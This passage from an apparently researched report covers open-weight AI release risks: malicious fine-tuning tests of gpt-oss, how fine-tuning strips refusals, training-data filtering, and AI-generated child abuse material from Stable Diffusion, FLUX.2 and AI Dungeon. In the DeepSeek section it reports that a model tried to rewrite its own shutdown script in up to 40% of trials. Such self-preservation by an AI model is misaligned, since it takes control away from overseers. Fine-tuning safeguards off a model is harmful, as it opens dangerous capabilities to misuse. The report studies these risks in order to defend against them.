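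| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four biology tests from the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Training helped much less in cybersecurity than in biology. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. That many attempts would be feasible when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

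OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also answered no to the second question, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The results contributed to the decision to publish but did not automatically determine it. OpenAI's policy also considers how an attack might happen and what safeguards are available.

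The evidence is stronger for the first answer than for the second. OpenAI's statement that another open model came close refers to gpt-oss as released. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in the biology comparison, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

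### What the test could not cover

OpenAI could establish only what its own team got out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try to teach the model the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Someone with better methods could get more out of the model, and the weights will still be available when such methods appear.

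Most of the biology test questions were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker might find difficult, so a score does not show whether a person could carry out an attack. The malicious fine-tuning covered only biology and cybersecurity. The researchers left out self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's policy, because the model was far from the policy's High threshold in that area. They also did not fine-tune it for everyday abuses such as fraud or harassment, which were prominent in the senators' letter.

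Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a model with its rivals again has the problem of a rising baseline for marginal risk. OpenAI's first question guards against this by setting a limit that does not depend on what other companies have published. The researchers also expected that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

Outsiders can fine-tune gpt-oss to check the findings, although OpenAI did not publish its own altered versions. But if they find a serious fault, OpenAI cannot withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems* puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month from a single website. OpenAI hosts GPT-4o itself, so in April 2025 it was able to restore an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

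### Why fine-tuning removes refusals

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous collection of text. Developers later train it to refuse dangerous questions, using far less data. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a model's abilities. More fine-tuning can change the wrapper again, and the old abilities return quickly because the model doesn't have to learn them from the beginning. This also explains why harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

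Researchers have tried to make this kind of protection more durable, and they often reported that their methods withstood thousands of training examples. But according to *Open Technical Problems*, even the best protection lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked the models. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

### Filtering the training data

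O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would be harder to corrupt if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched the text for terms associated with dangerous biology.

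The strongest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A gentler version also used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

They then tested the models on expert-written questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance in one version of the test, but their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. They next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia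 text quickly broke those added protections but did not affect the filtered models.

Even this attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think finding suitable text may be the bigger obstacle, since the documents and questions they used had cost another research team over $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how hard it would be to assemble a truly dangerous collection, or how well it would work.

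Filtering also did not stop models from answering well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could make up for much of what a model had never learned. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, at first prevented models from using the passage. No combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

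A hosted service could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology, while everyone else used the same model without it. With open weights, users can give the model any documents they have.

The method seems to work best for precise facts that appear in few documents. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model can produce abusive text without rare information. Filtering is also difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The experiment also used small models that were weak even for their size, and tested them with multiple-choice questions rather than practical tasks.

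OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets, but the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. The simplest explanation is that a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their program flagged. But the models also differed greatly in size and training, so the comparison can't confirm this. *Open Technical Problems*, which shares five authors with *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that results may depend on how a developer filters the data.

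### Research that needed the weights

Many of these findings depended on access to weights. Other researchers could show that protections failed after several hundred steps only because they could retrain the models without asking the inventors. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's filtered models and found that they resisted less well than filtering for biology would suggest. In both cases, public scrutiny corrected or qualified a hopeful result.

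O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study how missing training data changes a model's internal workings. Some of their tests altered the signals inside a model while it produced an answer, which an ordinary hosted service does not allow. *Open Technical Problems* also credits DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its time. Other researchers have used weights to reconstruct family trees of models and to test whether two developers trained their models independently. These methods could help trace a harmful variant to its origin or show that someone broke a licence.

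Releasing a model's weights does not reveal its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can therefore see what such a model does, and to some extent how, but often can't trace its behavior to the data it learned from.

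### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight language models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.AI's GLM and DeepSeek's models. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

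*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models lag behind hosted ones by finding when a publicly available hosted model had first matched each open model's score on a general index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December. Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, but by late 2026 Meta had neither the leading open model overall nor the leading American one. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found a longer delay in cybersecurity.

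| What the comparison measures | Open-weight models | Time behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days |
| General ability, September 2026 (Epoch AI's figure in Mozilla) | Average | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks a model can complete, September 2026 (Mozilla) | Average | About 4.4 months |
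| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

During this delay, only hosted models have a new ability, so developers can still monitor its use and defenders have some time to prepare. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally capable private models earlier, so the figures slightly understate how long the abilities have existed. A general index can hide a dangerous strength in one field, so a developer cannot judge a release by the model's overall score.

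Few developers have reported tests as demanding as OpenAI's. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems* had identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had published no assessment of its newest open models against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

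The Chinese government has encouraged open models while preparing to control them. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance the two. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that use through websites, apps and APIs would be exempt, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

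The proposed rules would therefore restrict the transfer of a model abroad but not foreigners' use of it on a hosted service. The same account reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, so the rules do not amount to a ban on open weights. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop the outflow but had not yet done so.

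DeepSeek published its own release policy on 3 December. It will approve hosted access and open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing any weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek will then assign the model to one of three levels in each field:

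- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but not the leading hosted ones. DeepSeek must check it against defined limits on dangerous ability, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and obtain approval from its ethics committee.
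- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the leading hosted models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis shows a documented safety margin below those limits, and the committee must approve.

Shortly before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that, in tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them. A hosted model's safety record can therefore be a poor guide to how its downloaded copy behaves. 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek had commissioned an independent evaluation from Concordia AI. Testing without filters is still less demanding than OpenAI's method, because it doesn't account for an attacker retraining the model.

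The ethics committee consists of DeepSeek's own managers and staff, including members of its product and operations teams. The policy requires the people who evaluate a model to work independently of those who manage its release. It relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits. DeepSeek has promised to explain each release in the model's documentation, but not to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

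The L1 threshold also rises when another company publishes a stronger model, so a model that needs the committee's approval today could qualify for the standard procedures a few months later.

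## Stable Diffusion and its training data: open image models and child abuse material

OpenAI had to estimate what people might do with the weights of gpt-oss, but several years of evidence show what people have done with image models. Stability AI published the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Artists and hobbyists quickly began using it, as did people who wanted sexual images of children.

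### Two image models released in 2022

Before 2022, faking a convincing photograph of a real person usually took skill with editing software, and AI tools often produced obvious fakes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two models, released within four months of each other, that changed this. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service. The company filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

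Stable Diffusion came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images, but Stability AI had no practical way to enforce its terms against someone running the model at home, and users could switch the filter off. The company had held a beta test but reported no red teaming for sexual images. The training data contained a good deal of pornography. The two models differed in their data as well as in who could download them, so comparing them can't show how much of the later abuse came from publishing the weights.

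At first, people mostly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of celebrities. Within months, volunteers had written software that made the model easier to use and adapt, and private individuals became targets too. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, counted more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on one dark web forum in a single month. It judged that 27% of the images it assessed were illegal.

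In the United States, companies and the public send reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though some concerned other abuses, such as AI-written guides to grooming. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of more than 440,000 for the first half of 2025. It compares this with 7,000 for 2023 and 2024, which conflicts with the 67,000 that other researchers report for 2024 alone. Reports are clearly rising, but they can also rise when a company starts scanning for more material, even if offending does not change.

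### Harm to real children

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reviews the evidence and rejects the claims that synthetic images hurt nobody and that they could keep people with a sexual interest in children away from real abuse. Much of the material shows real children. Some offenders use existing images of known victims, so a child who escaped abuse years ago can appear in new scenes of it. Others alter ordinary photographs of children who have never been abused. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened.

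Children are also making these images of each other. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used generative AI to create explicit images of other children. Kale and colleagues report another in which one in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. Blackmailers use fabricated images too. Police have to spend time working out whether a picture shows a child who is in danger now, and an altered image can hide the details that would help them find that child.

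Synthetic material harms the children who appear in it, whether or not it also leads people to abuse children in person. The evidence for this second harm is weaker. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic material may lead to such abuse by making it seem normal and by drawing in people who would otherwise have held back. They rely mainly on theories of sexual offending and on research into older kinds of material, and present the link as a risk rather than a measured effect.

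### Checking the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset compiled by the German non-profit LAION. The dataset contains more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption and automatic labels, such as an estimate of whether the image is explicit. It does not contain the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them from the links.

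In 2023 an outsider told the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre, that the dataset seemed to contain abuse material and that nobody had acted on the warning. David Thiel, who led the resulting investigation, described it to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The first sample produced no matches, but from September the researchers searched more systematically. They sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They passed matches for confirmation to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material. They also used software from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images not yet in any database, and compared fingerprints in the dataset with a list from NCMEC. The researchers did not view the images.

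In December 2023 the researchers reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links they checked no longer worked and abuse images are more likely than most to disappear from the web. Thiel guessed that the dataset had contained two to five times as many as the team found.

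LAION had known that its dataset might contain links to child abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), LAION's lead engineer had written in a public chat that the organisation had tried to remove such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION had filtered the images with an automatic classifier and a list of keywords, some of them poorly chosen. Thiel said that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation.

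Even that would not have made Stable Diffusion safe, because the model was also trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography, and it could combine the two. The suspected instances amounted to roughly one link in 1.5 million. The Stanford researchers thought these instances probably had some influence on the model, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly.

### A cleaned dataset and the models already trained

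LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset when the findings came out. Cleaning them was difficult because the files had a public change history. If LAION had just deleted the links to abuse images, the history would have shown which links it had removed, and so where to find the images. Other people also had copies, which LAION could not recall.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Working with the Stanford researchers, the IWF and the Canadian centre, it had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 validated ones. LAION called 2,236 an upper limit on the number that led to suspected abuse material, since many of the links were probably dead.

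Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. The Stanford researchers wanted hosts to stop distributing any model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. Thiel estimated that there were thousands of these. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people appeared to have used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. At the end of December 2023, he knew of no host that had removed a model in response.

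Runway, which had published version 1.5, took it down from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024. By then, people had been downloading it for almost two years. This removed the main official source, but users who had copies could still upload them. Kamachee and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that Stable Diffusion models trained on the original dataset were still in common use.

Thiel did not consider the findings an argument against open-source models, though he had expected people to treat them as one. His team could do the investigation only because LAION had published its data. He suspected that other image models had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies could check. He wanted developers of closed models to make their training data available for audits too.

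Outsiders could find the abuse material because the dataset was open, but the model trained on it stayed in circulation because its weights were open too. A developer could therefore let outsiders inspect its training data while keeping the weights private. Mozilla found that developers of open-weight models usually do the opposite, releasing the weights but not the data. LAION's openness exposed it to criticism that more secretive organisations avoided, which gives developers a reason to disclose less. Thiel noted that later versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards but that their developers revealed less about the training.

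### Screening modified models

Access to weights allows one useful kind of scrutiny. People often share small add-on files that change what an image model produces, and some are built for abuse. The largest sharing site, CivitAI, handles hundreds of thousands of add-ons. A site cannot test an add-on for this purpose by generating an illegal image with it, because doing so would be a crime in many countries.

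*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to screen add-ons without producing images. The method feeds random noise into a model with the add-on installed, measures the model's internal activity and stops before it creates an image. A classifier then compares the measurements with those from add-ons whose purpose is known.

The researchers first trained 1,000 add-ons on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training so that the classifier could not rely on accidental differences. They then tested the method on add-ons from public sites and, through organisations with legal authority, on some that offenders had made to produce child abuse material. The method reliably distinguished harmful add-ons from harmless ones. A simpler method based on the raw numbers in the files sometimes scored higher, partly because it had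 learned to recognise particular training datasets, so it might fail on add-ons trained on new datasets.

The new method looks only for add-ons trained directly on abusive material, so it does not cover files that look harmless but become harmful in combination. It also depends on a site choosing to use it. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 modified models on a single dark web forum, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims.

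### What the IWF's figures measure

The IWF publishes the most detailed regular figures on AI CSAM. Its analysts found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that total AI material rose by only 14%.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
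|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not published |
| AI-generated still images | About 7,000 | About 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Not published |
| Confirmed reports of all kinds | 291,730 | 312,030 | Not published |

The still-image figure for 2024 is the IWF's two-year total minus the videos and the 2025 material. It suggests that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos multiplied. IWF analysts say offenders may have moved from making pictures to making videos, although the IWF does not record this. The number of still images then rose again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF assessed more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year, so this comparison overstates longer-term growth.

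AI material also remains a small part of what the IWF handles. The 491 reports in 2025 were about 0.16% of the year's total given in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). One report can contain many images, so this percentage does not measure AI's share of all abuse images.

The IWF warns that its counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. If analysts discover a large forum, the annual total can jump even though the material on it is older. They cannot count images that an offender makes on a private computer and never shares. The figures show that AI-generated abuse videos went from rare to common in the places the IWF monitors, but not how many exist overall.

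The severity breakdown depends less than the total count on how much material analysts find. In 2025, 65% of the AI videos were in Category A, which under UK law covers the gravest abuse, including rape and sexual torture, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

Reports from children are also rising. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

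### Video models in 2025

The IWF thinks the release of several open-weight video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which models people were using. They could not legally or ethically study abuse material directly, so they counted sexual content in general and assumed it was a reasonable guide to non-consensual content.

They took the ten most popular families of open-weight video models on Hugging Face and searched for each on six Reddit forums, CivitAI and an archive of CivitAI models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was prominent throughout.

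| What the researchers counted | Wan 2.x's share of sexual results | Wan 2.x's share of other results |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions on Reddit | 40% | 16% |
| Modified models on CivitAI and the archive | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on CivitAI | 94% | 91% |

On the sexual Reddit forums, Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together made up 86% of mentions. This supports the finding that a few models dominate. It is weaker evidence that these models are unusually suited to abuse, because Wan 2.x also accounted for nearly all the ordinary videos on CivitAI. Offenders may use the same models as everyone else. Either way, safeguards on a handful of popular models matter much more than those on the rest.

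The developers of these models have reported little about safeguards. Four of the ten technical reports mentioned filtering sexual material from the training data, each in a paragraph or less. Only one mentioned testing for sexual content, and none described a staged release or a test of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply. Alibaba had reported filtering its training data, but gave so little detail that outsiders can't tell why the filtering seems to have worked poorly.

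Stable Diffusion 2.0, an earlier Stability AI model, offers some evidence that filtering can work. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data before releasing the model in November 2022. By 2025, CivitAI had 37,075 sexual models based on the 1.x versions and only 186 based on 2.x, which Kamachee and colleagues present as a success for filtering.

Much of that 199-fold difference reflects how few people used version 2 for anything. Users had made 49 sexual models for every 100 ordinary ones from the 1.x versions, and 20 for every 100 from 2.x, a reduction of about 60%. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual images. They could use the older versions instead because those weights were still available.

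Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful after an unsafe model becomes public. They compare the problem with online piracy, where determined users can always find a copy, but removing links from search results has increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are themselves minors, and a small obstacle may stop a teenager who would never learn to modify a model.

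Sites that host models can provide some of these obstacles. In May 2025 CivitAI banned models that imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules also prohibited them. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Pandey reports that Britain has since made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child abuse material or to distribute such a model, with a sentence of up to five years. In March 2026, IWF noted that no US federal law explicitly prohibited these models.

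### Removing children from the training data

Image models can combine children with adult sexual content, so child-safety organisations recommend keeping the two apart in training data. A developer can remove the pornography, as Stability AI did for version 2, or remove the images of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the second option in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

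They began by testing more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the pictures of children. In a dataset with 100 million such pictures, for example, it would miss six million.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse material. If a model trained on filtered data could still combine "child" and "glasses", it might also combine "child" with something harmful. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child with glasses and how old the child looked.

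They measured protection by the number of attempts a user would need to get the unwanted picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that produced the picture 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once in 299 attempts. A filter offers real protection only if it makes the required number of attempts very large.

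With the filters that Creţu and colleagues tested, at most 12 attempts were enough to produce an image of a child with glasses with high probability. The children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models, but fine-tuning the model on pictures of children removed nearly all of this effect. Fine-tuning could also restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. The researchers concluded that filtering out children gave limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

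A company that hosts a model can stop a user who repeatedly tries to generate child abuse material, although the case of the chatbot Grok later showed that hosting alone does not guarantee this. Someone who has the model's weights can keep trying unobserved, or fine-tune the model first.

Filtering also made the models worse at harmless tasks. They had more difficulty producing images of playgrounds, and requests for a "woman" or "mother" produced young women less often.

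*Deep Ignorance* reported better results from filtering dangerous biology out of language models' training data, but filtering seemed to work best for precise facts found in few documents. Pictures of children are very common, and a model needs to learn only roughly what a child looks like. Removing pornography may work better than removing images of children, but nobody has compared the two in the same experiment. The glasses test also can't show exactly how a model would behave with abusive material. Kale and colleagues consider it an open question whether any amount of partial filtering can guarantee safety.

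### What developers promised

In 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network, published a set of principles called Safety by Design. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Stability AI were among the companies that agreed to follow them. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* sets out what the company promised for each stage of a model's life:

- **Development:** remove and report abuse material in the training data, keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, and test the model for its ability to produce abuse material, within the law.
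- **Release:** assess a model before hosting it, release it in phases when the risks are unknown, and describe child-safety measures in its documentation.
- **Maintenance:** remove abusive models and services from the company's platforms, and keep safeguards up to date.

Stability AI also promised to publish a transparency report every year from 2025. Such reports depend on what a company chooses to disclose, and independent evidence on compliance is patchy. Ó Ciardha and colleagues found that developers did not consistently filter their training data as recommended. According to Kale and colleagues, some developers test with harmless substitutes for abuse material and others avoid such testing altogether. Legal limits on testing partly explain this, but the law does not stop developers from describing how they filtered their data. Kale and colleagues note that developers usually describe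 their safeguards only in general terms.

Stability AI's record since the pledge is mixed. Kamachee and colleagues examined the technical report for Stable Virtual Camera, a video model the company released in 2025. They found a licence passage about non-consensual sexual images, but no mention of data filtering, testing or staged release. The company may have taken these steps without reporting them, although the pledge included a promise to document child-safety measures.

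### FLUX.2 as a test of safer open weights

Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders helped create Stable Diffusion, argues that developers can publish weights and still prevent much of the abuse. Its evidence comes from FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight image models. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company removed pornography from the training data and worked with the IWF to remove known abuse images. It then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress their ability to produce sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent.

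Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside testing firm, to try to obtain such images from the models with nearly 4,000 requests, and people reviewed the results. Cinder ran the same tests on rival open-weight models and on earlier versions of FLUX.2, which let the company estimate the marginal risk of its release. The finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and 77% to 98% fewer than the earlier versions.

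These are large improvements, and the company published more about its safeguards than any of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied. However, it reported mainly relative figures. If an earlier version had failed on 500 of 1,000 requests, a 77% reduction would still leave 115 failures, while a 98% reduction would leave 10. Being ten times safer than a rival also means less if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

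Black Forest Labs adds that ordinary moderation can eliminate most of the remaining failures. This applies to businesses that run the model for customers and keep the filters on. The company's licence for its most capable open models requires filters, but Stability AI's licence did little to restrain people who ran Stable Diffusion privately.

The biggest gap is that the tests, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges, could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning. The company expects that removing them will take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models, but offers no measurements. Kamachee and colleagues found that modified versions of open models, rather than the originals, were a major source of misuse, and they named earlier Flux models among the main image models used for sexual deepfakes. Creţu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could undo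 even perfect filtering of one concept. However, one method that Kamachee and colleagues cite kept an image model from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, though Black Forest Labs has not shown that its own method can do the same.

FLUX.2 is therefore good evidence that a developer can make an open model much harder to misuse in its released form, which may be enough to stop casual offenders, but it doesn't show that the safeguards will stop people who modify models and share the results. Outsiders could test this by fine-tuning FLUX.2 on a harmless substitute for abuse material, as Creţu and colleagues did with their models, and by counting the modified versions that appear on sharing sites. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it could not fully withdraw the models if the safeguards failed.

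## AI Dungeon and Grok: hosted models that produced sexual content about children

Unlike Black Forest Labs with FLUX.2, a developer that hosts its model can change it for every user at once and monitor how people use it. OpenAI could do both with GPT-3 in 2021, and Elon Musk's company xAI could do both with its chatbot Grok in late 2025. Users still got both models to produce sexual content about children before the developers intervened.

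### AI Dungeon

In the game AI Dungeon, a player types what a character says or does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a company in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 using GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had published the month before. The game attracted 100,000 players in its first month. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), some players valued it for sexual stories, while others complained that it brought up sex unprompted. From the early months, players also warned online that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse weeks before the launch, but it could not monitor the game.

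That changed in July 2020, when Latitude added GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its API. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it made an exception for Latitude.

The two companies give different accounts of who noticed the problem first. OpenAI told WIRED that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to generate stories about sexual encounters involving children. Latitude's account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, says the company learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and then approached OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude describes published stories and OpenAI's system could also detect private ones. Either way, GPT-3 had been running in the game for months before either company noticed the problem.

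OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit stories about the sexual exploitation of children, and Latitude agreed with the change. But OpenAI gave Latitude very little time to build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude believed OpenAI might cut the game off if it did neither, so it built a simple filter. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April without telling players.

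The filter made serious mistakes. One complaint was that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning, which suggests that the filter reacted to young ages regardless of what they described. The first version also banned accounts automatically, sometimes by mistake. By early May, OpenAI was telling WIRED that Latitude must use OpenAI's filtering technology.

Some players lost their accounts over text that the model had written, because the filter counted every bad passage against the player. Some of that text resulted from faulty training data. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories without screening them properly, and players found unsafe material among them. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe data.

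### Players' objections about privacy

Latitude also planned to have people read the stories its filter flagged. Many players used the game to write sexual fiction about adults, which Latitude allowed, and they had thought of their unpublished stories as private. Some said they accepted moderation of published stories but not of unpublished ones.

Two leaks made matters worse. A player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, and downloaded several hundred thousand that players had created over four days in April. He found that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. On 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 story excerpts on the forum 4chan. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook, the leak came from a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI recognise sexual content involving children. OpenAI had shared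 players' private stories with its labelling supplier without Latitude's knowledge.

Latitude stopped its manual review in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier. According to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, the company now encrypts stored stories, never moderates unpublished ones, and relies on automatic limits on what the model will write. OpenAI had been able to impose its rules within weeks because Latitude depended on it for models, but it lost that power once Latitude moved to another supplier.

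### What large hosted services do now

OpenAI now applies a similar rule to every company that builds on its models. According to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI tells a developer when one of the developer's users tries to upload or generate abuse material, and gives the developer a chance to ban that user. If the developer lets a pattern of abuse continue, OpenAI bans the developer.

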